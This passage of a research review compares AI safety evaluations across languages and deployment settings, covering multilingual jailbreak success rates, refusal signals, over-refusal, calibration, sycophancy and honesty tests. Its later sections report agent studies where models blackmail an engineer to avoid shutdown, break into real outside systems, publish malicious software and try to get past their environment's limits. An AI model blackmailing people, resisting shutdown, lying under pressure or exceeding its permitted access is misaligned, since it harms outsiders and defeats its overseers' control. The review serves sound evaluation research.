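English had the lowest rate in every row. Llama-3.1-8B looks much safer in Korean than in Swahili on AdvBench, but the order reverses on MultiJail. A researcher who used only one of these sets could have misjudged which language needed more work.

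### Whether languages share one refusal signal

Some researchers look for an explanation inside the models. A model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts. Part of this difference, called the refusal direction, is closely tied to whether the model refuses. If a model used the same refusal direction in every language, safety training in English might also protect users of other languages.

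Xinpeng Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that languages share a refusal signal. According to Ivanova, they compared 14 languages and found that the refusal directions were nearly parallel. A direction measured in a language where the model refused reliably also influenced refusals in the others. But Wang and colleagues also found that outside English, models often fail to separate harmful from harmless prompts clearly, so a harmful prompt may not set off the shared signal.

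Their languages were mostly well resourced. The only clear exception, Yoruba, fitted the pattern less well. When Ivanova repeated the analysis with her additional languages, the signals measured in English and Belarusian had broad effects across languages. Those measured in Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect, even in those two languages. The model also separated harmful from harmless prompts best in English, less well in Belarusian, and poorly in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. This part of the analysis doesn't depend on WildGuard, so it gives some independent support to her finding that English and Belarusian are safer than the other three.

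Oppong and colleagues found that little of the English difference between harmful and safe prompts reappeared when the prompts were in any of four African languages. The share was below 10% for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language in their main results, and slightly negative for half of the 12. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%. Native speakers also noticed that Llama handled refusals somewhat better in Swahili than in the other three languages.

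Miao and colleagues' results fall between these positions. They compared English with nine other languages and found that only a small part of the internal activity linked to refusal was shared. Attacks tended to succeed less often in languages that shared more of it with English.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wang and colleagues limited their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model already refuses most harmful prompts. Ivanova, like Oppong and colleagues, mostly studied languages in which safety training had not taken effect. The negative results also warrant caution. Ivanova tested only one model. She found that the Bashkir and Tajik signals most resembled the English one at different depths in the network, so measuring at a single depth may have missed part of them. Oppong and colleagues note that their models split Amharic text into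 many small fragments, which can distort the measurements.

The shared signal can't replace testing in a new language. The evidence for sharing is strongest in languages where the model refuses reliably, and a developer would have to test the model's responses to know whether the new language is one of them.

### Local harms in ten countries

These comparisons vary only the language. *XL-SafetyBench*, released in May 2026, also varies the country and the harms. Its 5,500 test cases cover ten country-language pairs: the United States (English), France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India (Hindi), Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates (Arabic). Of the cases, 4,500 are disguised harmful requests and 1,000 are innocent requests that contain a cultural mistake.

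The harmful requests covered 25 types of harm that were the same in every country and 25 that were specific to each country. One South Korean type was fraud involving *jeonse*, a large lump-sum deposit that tenants pay on a home. Language models proposed the local harms and wrote requests in the local language, and two native speakers per country chose the best. An automated attacker then disguised each request, for example as a message from a professor who needed data for a study. The researchers kept three versions of each request, one that had worked against each of three older models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

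They tested 37 models, of which ten were leading international models and 27 were built for particular countries. An attack counted as successful if the model gave harmful information or even partial or indirect guidance. These are the success rates for seven of the international models:

| Model | US | Türkiye | Japan | South Korea | UAE | Average, 10 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4% | 2.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
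| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 6.0% | 7.1% | 21.1% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.1% | 9.3% | 19.6% | 29.1% | 40.4% | 18.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 31.3% | 21.1% | 38.9% | 26.2% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 30.9% | 38.9% | 61.8% | 78.4% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 33.8% | 58.0% | 45.3% | 63.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.8% |

Attack success rates varied more by model than by country. Averages for the ten international models ranged from 2.8% to 98.8%, while country averages ranged from 34.5% in the US to 57.0% in the UAE. Testing only in the US could still have been badly misleading. Grok 4.20 did slightly better there than Claude Opus 4.6, but attacks on Grok succeeded between 21% and 48% of the time in the other nine countries. The US also wasn't the safest country for every model, since attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded less often in Türkiye.

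These rates are much higher than one might expect from the *AfriGuard* results, mainly because the prompts are attacks that had already worked on other models. That selection may also have affected the ranking. The three older models came from OpenAI and Google, so the selected attacks may work better on newer models from those two companies than on Claude.

The differences between countries are harder to interpret because each country has its own prompts and a single language. A high rate in the UAE could come from Arabic, the local subject matter or harder attacks. Attacks based on local types of harm succeeded slightly more often than those based on shared types (45.3% compared with 44.2%). But the attacks based on shared types also used local details, such as the names of local banks, so this comparison probably understates the effect of local content.

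The main judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of 700 responses, with a kappa of 0.66. These figures combine seven countries and leave out France, Indonesia and Türkiye. The researchers simulated random mistakes by the judge, and the ranking of models barely changed. But the simulation would not have revealed whether the judge missed more unsafe answers in some languages than in others, for example more in Hindi than in German.

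### Models that look safe because they fail to engage

*XL-SafetyBench* separates refusals from non-engagement, meaning irrelevant or incoherent replies. This distinction matters because, among the 27 country-specific models, those with lower attack success rates tended to have higher non-engagement rates (correlation −0.81).

Part of this correlation is arithmetic. Every response is a successful attack, a refusal or a case of non-engagement, so the three shares add up to 100%. If a model almost never refuses, each additional incoherent reply means one fewer successful attack. The individual results are therefore more informative. Seven of the models had attack success rates below 35%:

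| Model | Country | Attack success | Non-engagement | Refusal | Refusals as a share of engaged replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% | 78% |
| Teuken-7B | Germany | 17.6% | 54.4% | 28.0% | 61% |
| Kumru-2B | Türkiye | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% | 68% |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% | 11% |
| SOLAR-100B | South Korea | 32.0% | 33.1% | 34.9% | 52% |
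| Iberian-7B | Spain | 32.9% | 27.1% | 40.0% | 55% |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% | 65% |

A model can have a lower attack success rate than another while refusing far fewer attacks. Of the two Indian models, which were tested on the same prompts, Param2-17B had the lower attack success rate, but it refused only 3.1% of the attacks, while Sarvam-105B refused nearly two-thirds.

CroissantLLM is a less clear case. It refused 78% of the time when it engaged, so non-engagement isn't the whole reason for its low attack success rate. But it scored close to chance on a general knowledge test, and the researchers had to exclude 100 of its 450 responses, mostly because the prompts were too long for it. The leading international models almost always engaged, so non-engagement has little effect on their attack success rates.

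### Cultural sensitivity

The other 1,000 cases in *XL-SafetyBench* test whether a model notices a cultural or legal problem that the user hasn't mentioned. In Türkiye, for example, many people consider throwing away bread disrespectful, so one scenario includes a plan to do this among the details of a larger task. The model passes if it points out the problem.

Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 76% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 detected 73%, compared with 25% for Grok 4.20 and 12% for Llama 4 Maverick. The ten international models detected an average of 70% in the US, 60% in South Korea, and 38% in both India and Türkiye. The best of the 27 country-specific models, South Korea's EXAONE-236B, detected only 30%, so training a model on a country's language does not guarantee that it will detect local taboos.

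Resistance to attacks and cultural sensitivity don't always go together. Across all ten international models, those with lower attack success rates tended to detect more cultural problems (correlation −0.74). Without the three open-weight models, the correlation was −0.27, which could easily be due to chance with only seven models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best cultural score even though 43% of attacks on it succeeded.

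Models often fail to mention a taboo in a longer scenario even when they can recognize it in a direct question. The ten models recognized 83% of the problems in short, direct questions, compared with 50% of the same problems in the longer scenarios. Grok 4.20's rate fell from 84% to 25%. The longer prompts also differed in other ways, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to distraction.

Kang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different test in *AdaCultureSafe*. They collected 4,800 descriptions of customs and norms in 22 countries. For each description, a language model wrote five multiple-choice questions to test knowledge and five offensive questions to test whether the tested model would answer respectfully. When one of the offensive questions prompted it to criticize ancestor worship in Vietnam, Llama-3.1-8B suggested that the practice could be seen as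 a moral failing.

The three models in the main results answered 81% to 89% of the knowledge questions correctly but averaged only 54 to 60 out of 100 for respect. Knowledge about a custom had almost no correlation with respect toward it (−0.05 to 0.03). Two LLM judges scored respect, and their scores agreed fairly well with human scores (kappa of 0.77).

The near-zero correlations are not very surprising, because the models knew most of the customs well, which left little variation in knowledge to compare with respect. The offensive questions also mainly test whether a model will push back against a hostile user, which it can do without knowing much about the custom. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Kang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to use cultural knowledge in its answers. Its respect score rose by 12 points while its knowledge score rose by only 0.2, so its respect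 score had probably not been low for lack of knowledge.

The study complements *AfriGuard* because its questions weren't in the countries' own languages. Qwen2.5-7B scored 73 for respect on questions about the US and 50 on questions about Saudi Arabia, a difference that a change of language can't explain. Llama-3.1-8B showed a different pattern, scoring highest on New Zealand and about average on the US.

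### Refusing harmless requests

There is much less evidence on over-refusal by language. Azime and colleagues report that refusal rates for benign prompts were generally low in English and the ten African languages. Both classifiers they used to detect refusals have weaknesses. One wasn't trained for African languages and can process only short texts. The team trained the other on data in which every harmful prompt came with a refusal and every benign prompt came with a helpful answer. Because this classifier takes both the prompt and the response as input, it may have learned to detect harmful prompts instead of refusals. In that case, it would label few responses to benign prompts as refusals even if the model refused many of them.

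The benign prompts were also fairly easy. Models are unlikely to refuse a question about how to register a charity, whatever the language. A harder test would use innocent requests that sound dangerous, as *XSTest* does in English, phrased the way native speakers of each language would phrase them.

In *XL-SafetyBench*, the ten international models gave relevant replies to at least 96.9% of the innocent cultural scenarios, which is some indirect evidence that they seldom rejected them outright. However, these scenarios contained cultural mistakes, and few would have sounded dangerous.

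Weaker models can be unhelpful without refusing. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model that, before additional training, appeared to refuse all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa. An LLM judge rated 96.2% of these refusals as low quality, and the model was unhelpful on 74.4% of benign prompts. In many cases it had failed to engage with the Hausa text.

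The strongest sign of a language difference in a recent model comes from Azime and colleagues, who were looking for a model to judge other models' responses. Even when the prompt was benign, Claude Fable 5 blocked or failed to return 12 of 350 judgments in English (3.4%) and 40 of 370 in African languages (10.8%). Judging responses is an unusual task, so ordinary users might not see the same difference.

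Guard classifiers can also block harmless requests before they reach a chatbot. In the *AfriGuard* tests, Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly erred by missing harmful prompts in African languages, while the other guards were more likely to flag harmless ones. Two companies using the same chatbot in Hausa could therefore have opposite problems if they chose different guards.

Ivanova and Faruna report how often their models refused harmful prompts in Bashkir, Tajik and Igala, but not how often they refused benign ones. If a developer raised the refusal rate in one of these languages, these results could not serve as a baseline for checking whether the model had also started to refuse ordinary questions.

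## What tests show about honesty across languages

A chatbot that refuses every harmful request in Yoruba can still give Yoruba speakers false answers. Whether that makes it dishonest depends on what honesty means, and researchers use the word for at least four things:

| Meaning | What a test asks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the answers true? | The chatbot gives the wrong figure for Nigeria's birth rate |
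| Not inventing facts | Does the chatbot make up details when it has no information? | It describes a law that doesn't exist |
| Calibrated confidence | Are answers with a stated confidence of 90% right about 90% of the time? | They are right 70% of the time |
| Not asserting what it treats as false | Does the chatbot contradict the answer it gives to a neutral question? | It names a drug's side effect in reply to a plain question, but denies it when its instructions are to sell the drug |

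Only the last of these failures is lying in the ordinary sense. A drop in accuracy in a new language doesn't show that a model is lying, because a model trained on little Hausa text may have the facts wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which introduces a test of lying, warns that developers often mistake tests of accuracy for tests of honesty.

A model's confidence can match its accuracy fairly well even in a language where its answers are little better than guesses. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. In Yoruba it got 27% right, when guessing among the four options would get 25%, but its confidence was off by only 8 percentage points on average, compared with 14 points in French, where it got 51% right.

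### Accuracy on translated and local questions

Many tests of truthfulness start from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 English questions about common misconceptions. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) tested 12 open models on professional translations of these questions into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish, and found that truthfulness differed less between English and these languages than the researchers had expected.

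*Uhura* (2024) provides human translations of TruthfulQA and of school science questions into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. A model that does badly on both sets in Zulu probably has trouble with the language or with facts in general, while one that does badly only on TruthfulQA may be repeating misconceptions. But a misconception common among English speakers may be unknown to Zulu speakers, who may have others that TruthfulQA omits.

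Faulty translations and judges can distort the measured gap between languages. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on multiple-choice questions in six languages. When they compared the chosen options with the answer key, accuracy was 19.8 percentage points higher in English than in Hindi. With an LLM judge, the gap would have been only 3.8 points, because the judge accepted many wrong answers. The 19.8-point figure may be too high, because reviewers found major defects in up to 10 of the 24 questions they checked in Hindi and Chinese, compared with 2 of 24 in English.

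Translated tests also can't show whether a model knows local facts. *NaijaFacts* (2026) separates knowledge from language by asking the same 100 questions about official health and population statistics for Nigeria, the UK and the US, in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Nigerian Pidgin and English. If a model does badly in Hausa for all three countries, the language is probably the problem, whereas a model that does badly on Nigeria in every language, including English, probably lacks the facts.

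Translating a question into English may not help with missing facts. *MSQA* (2026), which uses questions originally written in each language, found direct English evidence for the answers to only 43 of its 913 non-English questions. Translation and document search improved the results only modestly.

### Invented facts

Two studies seem to disagree about whether models hallucinate (invent plausible but false content) more in lower-resource languages, which have less digital text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested six families of open models with 51,133 prompts in 30 languages. It found no clear relationship between the share of an answer's text that was hallucinated and how much digital text the language has. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) tested five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic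 and found higher hallucination rates in the lower-resource languages, especially Icelandic. For the smallest model, up to 60% of answers contained at least one hallucination.

The two studies measure different things. If an average of 5% of the words are hallucinated in both 400-word English answers and 200-word Swahili answers, the rates are equal, but the English answers contain twice as much false text and are more likely to contain at least some. Islam and colleagues found more hallucinated text in high-resource languages, because the answers were longer.

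Both studies also rely on automated detectors. Islam and colleagues corrected for their detector's errors in each language, but they had human labels for only five languages, all high-resource. For the other 25, they estimated the errors from text into which GPT-4 had inserted false statements. These inserted statements were easier to detect. In German, the detector's F1 score was 89.5 out of 100 on GPT-4's labels and 65.0 on human labels. The lack of a relationship is therefore weak evidence that low-resource languages are no worse.

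A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it rarely answers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes research in which models had the lowest rates in Swahili and Yoruba, probably because they often replied that they didn't know.

*PhantomBench* (2026) is a cleaner test because its questions are about things that don't exist, so any confident description must be invented. It isn't multilingual, but native speakers could extend it to their own languages by making up plausible local medicines, villages or laws.

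### Reading a calibration curve

When a chatbot states how likely its answer is to be right, researchers can measure its calibration as they would for a clinical prediction model. The stated confidence is the predicted probability, and a correct answer is the outcome. Researchers can group the answers by stated confidence and plot the share that are right in each group. A perfectly calibrated chatbot's calibration curve is a diagonal line.

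Suppose that answers stated with 90% confidence are right 88% of the time in English and 70% in another language. On a calibration plot, the English point would be 2 percentage points below the diagonal and the other point 20. Based on the stated confidence, users of the other language would expect 10 wrong answers in 100, but they would get 30. With 100 such answers per language, the margins of error would be about 6 points for English and 9 for the other language, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

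One point doesn't show the shape of the curve, though. Statisticians estimate the calibration slope from answers at all levels of confidence, by fitting

ln(odds of being right) = intercept + slope × ln(stated odds)

The stated odds are 9 to 1 at 90% confidence and 1 to 1 at 50%. Here are two curves that both fit the 70% result:

| Stated confidence | Right in English (slope 1) | Right in the other language, if the slope is 1 | Right in the other language, if the slope is 0.39 |
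|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26% | 10% | 42% |
| 50% | 45% | 21% | 50% |
| 70% | 66% | 38% | 58% |
| 90% | 88% | 70% | 70% |

With a slope of 1, the chatbot's stated odds of being right are almost four times too high at every confidence level. With a slope of 0.39, it is overconfident when its stated confidence is high but underconfident when it is low, so a user who ignored answers with 30% confidence would discard many correct ones. A slope near 0 would mean that stated confidence is almost unrelated to whether an answer is right.

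The slope is hard to estimate if a chatbot almost always reports high confidence. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models rated the difficulty of texts and gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 9. Their confidence was rarely below 7, even when their difficulty ratings were inaccurate. After rescaling, their average confidence was slightly lower for non-English texts (0.77) than for English ones (0.81).

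### Evidence on confidence

The most useful test of stated confidence in recent models is by Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*. He asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they answered each question. The questions included 750 trivia questions in English, the same questions in Marathi, and 201 questions that native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports. These are the expected calibration errors, in percentage points:

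| Model | When it stated its confidence | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local Marathi facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Before answering | 19.5 | 20.5 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | After answering | 19.4 | 18.9 | 28.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Before answering | 7.1 | 12.2 | 37.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | After answering | 7.7 | 12.2 | 25.5 |

Translating the trivia questions made little difference for GPT-5.4 and a moderate difference for Claude, but both models did much worse on local facts. Their predictions before answering barely distinguished the local questions they would get right from those they would get wrong, with c-statistics of 0.52 and 0.56. A developer who tested only translated trivia would have missed most of the problem. Kale cautions that the local questions also differed from the trivia in other ways. He didn't ask them in English, so the results can't separate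 the effect of the facts themselves from the effect of asking in Marathi.

Zhou and colleagues covered more languages, but they measured the probability that a model assigned to its chosen option, not the confidence it stated. Llama 3's average calibration error was 4.6 points in English and 23.1 in the other 14 languages. Qwen3, trained on 119 languages, had a much smaller gap (12.1 in English and 13.7 in the others). Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in every language tested. Applying the same confidence correction to all models outside English would therefore make some of them less well calibrated.

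These probabilities are a poor guide to how well calibrated a model's stated confidence is. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured both for Gemma-3-4B on the same questions and found a calibration error of 50 points for the probabilities and 78 for the stated confidence.

The language used to ask a model whether an answer is true can also affect its confidence in that answer. Yeom and colleagues kept each answer fixed and changed only the language of the question, which moved the average calibration error by up to 4 points. In one case, the model's confidence in a correct French answer was 1.00 when the question was in English and below 0.001 when it was in Hindi.

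Most people see a model's confidence expressed in words such as "I think" or "definitely" rather than as a percentage. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou had GPT-4o, now an old model, include such a phrase in its answers to 7,494 questions per language. Of its strongly worded answers, 11% were wrong in English, 15% to 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. Some of this difference reflects lower accuracy outside English.

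Rathi and colleagues also asked bilingual people whether they would rely on an answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but readers gave hedges less weight in that language, so the extra hedging protected them less than it would have in English.

### Giving in to the user

A sycophantic model may abandon an answer it treats as true, or it may never have known the answer. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, separated these cases by asking a question neutrally and then objecting to the answer, for example by telling the model that most people disagree. These are the shares of initially correct answers that changed, for 100 TruthfulQA questions per language:

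| Model | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.3% | 45.7% | 46.5% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.3% | 30.0% | 45.9% | 39.3% | 21.8% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25.6% | 18.8% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 20.5% | 23.0% |

English was the worst language for Qwen, although Qwen was also most accurate in English. Most of the answers Llama changed had been wrong, so the total rate of changed answers would have exaggerated how often it gave up a correct one. Some of the correct answers may also have been lucky guesses, and dropping a guess isn't dishonest.

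Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, report the opposite pattern in 38 languages. They gave six open models an opinion and two fixed replies, one agreeing and one not, and recorded which reply each model assigned a higher probability. Mistral 7B favored agreement 28% of the time in high-resource languages and 57% in languages nearly absent from its training, such as Lao. But a model that couldn't understand Lao and chose at random would favor agreement about 50% of the time, so much of this increase could be confusion. Random choice doesn't explain why some models favored agreement more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics, though the wording of the translated replies might.

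Agreement alone is weak evidence of sycophancy. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, asked older models about 353 opinions on subjects such as abortion and climate change. GPT-4o mini agreed with 160 of them in Arabic and 63 in English. The prompts attributed each opinion to a friend of the user, and the researchers didn't test whether the model would also agree with the opposite view, so it may have leaned toward different positions in the two languages.

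### Political and historical answers that change with the language

Some questions should get different answers in different languages. *Location Not Found* (2026) collects questions whose right answer depends on where the user probably lives, such as what the minimum wage is. Different answers about disputed history are harder to justify. According to *Same question, different history* (2026), a student who asks in Portuguese about the invention of the airplane may read about the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont, while one who asks in English may not. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that questions in Korean often got answers favorable to Korea, for example on whether the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo belongs to Korean or Chinese history. Questions in Japanese rarely got answers favorable to Japan.

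Some models and tests show little of this effect. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss referendum questions to models in four languages. GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same answers in all of them, while the answers from Mistral and Llama often changed. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found only marginal differences when it translated English prompts about disputes between countries into Russian, French and Chinese.

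Researchers need to ask each question several times in the same language to see how much the answers vary between runs. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found differences between answers in Romanian, Hungarian and Russian, but answers also varied widely between identical runs. Even a consistent difference between languages doesn't show that a model is lying, because it may treat one account as true in Korean and another in Chinese.

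### Deliberate deception

To detect a lie, researchers have to know what the model treats as true. In MASK, they ask the model about a fact neutrally, then again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. MASK, which has over 1,500 examples, showed that leading models readily lied under pressure. There appears to be no comparable test outside English. The 50 studies of low-resource languages that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed mostly concern harmful content.

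Reading a model's internal activity does not yet avoid this problem. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) trained classifiers to tell from this activity whether a model knew an answer. A classifier trained on English was 89% accurate in English and 79% in Khmer.

A minimal test in Hausa would need native speakers to write neutral questions, prompts that pressure the model to lie, and similar control prompts that give no reason to lie. Researchers would ask each neutral question several times in Hausa and keep only the facts on which the model answers consistently. They should let the model answer "unsure", as *SWORD* (2026) does in its multilingual test of false statements, so that fewer guesses count as beliefs. Native speakers would then label each reply under pressure as consistent with the neutral answer, contradictory, evasive or incoherent.

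The choice of denominator could reverse the result. Here are invented figures for a test of 500 facts:

| Language | Facts with consistent neutral answers | Contradicted under pressure | Share of all 500 | Share of consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 450 | 90 | 18% | 20% |
| Hausa | 200 | 60 | 12% | 30% |

The model seems more honest in Hausa if researchers divide the number of lies by all 500 facts, but only because it knows fewer facts that it could lie about. The 200 facts it knows in Hausa are probably also the better-known ones, so the fairest comparison would use only facts on which it answers consistently in both languages.

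## What tests show about safety behavior across deployment contexts

The same chatbot, in the same language, can answer an exam question, talk to a worried person about their symptoms, or work alone for hours with access to other software. Each use is a separate site, as an emergency department and a family doctor's office are for a clinical prediction model.

### From complete questions to real conversations

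*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (all now old models), while a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

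Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one of the listed conditions 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a listed condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as these participants, and its odds of naming a listed condition were 1.76 times as high.

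The 94.9% describes the models' answers, but the 34.5% describes what people wrote down after talking to them. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, split the gap into steps:

| What the model received | Whose answer counts | At least one listed condition |
|---|---|---|
| The doctors' full scenario | The model's | 95% |
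| One message written by a participant | The model's | 83% |
| A conversation with a participant | The model's | 64% |
| A conversation with a participant | The participant's | 34% |

The size of each step depends on the order of the changes, so the 19-point drop between single messages and conversations is a rough estimate of the effect of a longer exchange. The last 30 points depend on what participants did with the answers, which testing the answers alone could not have shown. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants wrote down an average of 1.3, of which 39% were right, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

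Part of the problem was that people left out needed information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Simulated participants were a poor substitute for real ones. Language models playing the patient named a listed condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. If the simulation had overestimated success by the same amount in every scenario, researchers could have corrected for it, as they do when they recalibrate a clinical model. But people did not do better in the scenarios where simulated patients did better. The slopes relating the two were between −0.17 and −0.01, although they are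 very uncertain because there were only ten scenarios per model.

The participants were not ill, and newer models may ask better questions. Still, the gap between good advice and good decisions appears among health workers as well as members of the public. Raman and colleagues describe a study in which health workers preferred the notes they wrote with a language model's help, but got no better at deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria.

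### From chat to agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as email or a web browser. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved badly as agents. They put a model in a fictional workplace and gave it a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut the model down. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools, and the researchers concluded that the lack of safety training with tools was largely responsible for the bad behavior.

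Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI always behaved well. Its rate of misbehavior on the tests fell from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this training text. But training on examples like the tests did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

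The researchers also tried training the AI on conversations they wrote, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These conversations resemble the tests much less, because the AI has no tools and no dilemma of its own. Training on them lowered misbehavior on the tests as much as the earlier training did, with one twenty-eighth of the text, and also improved the audit results.

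A clinical statistician would recognize the first result as a form of overfitting. A model trained on cases like those in the test can score better without becoming much safer elsewhere, and its score is then no longer a useful warning. Anthropic had trained the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on such cases. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which lacked this training.

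Small changes in the setup also affected behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the tests when the instructions gave the AI a name other than Claude. Companies often give their chatbots names of their own, which is a reason to test a product under the name its users will see. In another experiment, behavior on the agent tests improved faster when the researchers added more varied system prompts and descriptions of unneeded tools to the training chats, while leaving the harmful requests unchanged.

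Other work at Anthropic is consistent with this. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given the same final safety training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended behavior they had been trained on earlier. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

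The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy, using several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with many turns of conversation. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, whose advice training also carried over. Training against a test can improve behavior beyond that test, but researchers need a different test to find out whether it has.

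### From a simulation to the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error gave them access to the real internet. There were seven runs across the incidents, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

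The models responded differently to signs that their surroundings were real:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise.
- An unreleased research model stopped once it realized that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack.
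- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried several times to abandon the task, but also broke into systems belonging to outsiders.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behavior this serious. None of them included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave the model some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. The models also ran without the filters that protect Anthropic's products, and the company found that the filters for one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The incidents are therefore poor evidence about ordinary use of the products, but they show that the tests had missed a weakness in the models.

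Anthropic then built simulated scenarios to see how often its models would behave in similar ways. One was a security exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Another used ordinary programming and data tasks that the model couldn't finish without testing or breaking the limits of its environment. These are the shares of runs in which each model misbehaved:

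| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to get past the limits in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The correlation between the two columns is only about 0.2. Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to get past the limits in the second scenario, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the security exercises. The columns count different kinds of misbehavior, and Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order of the models. The rates are also probably higher than in real use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. Even so, a developer who tested only one scenario could have drawn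 the wrong conclusion about several models.

### When a model recognizes a test

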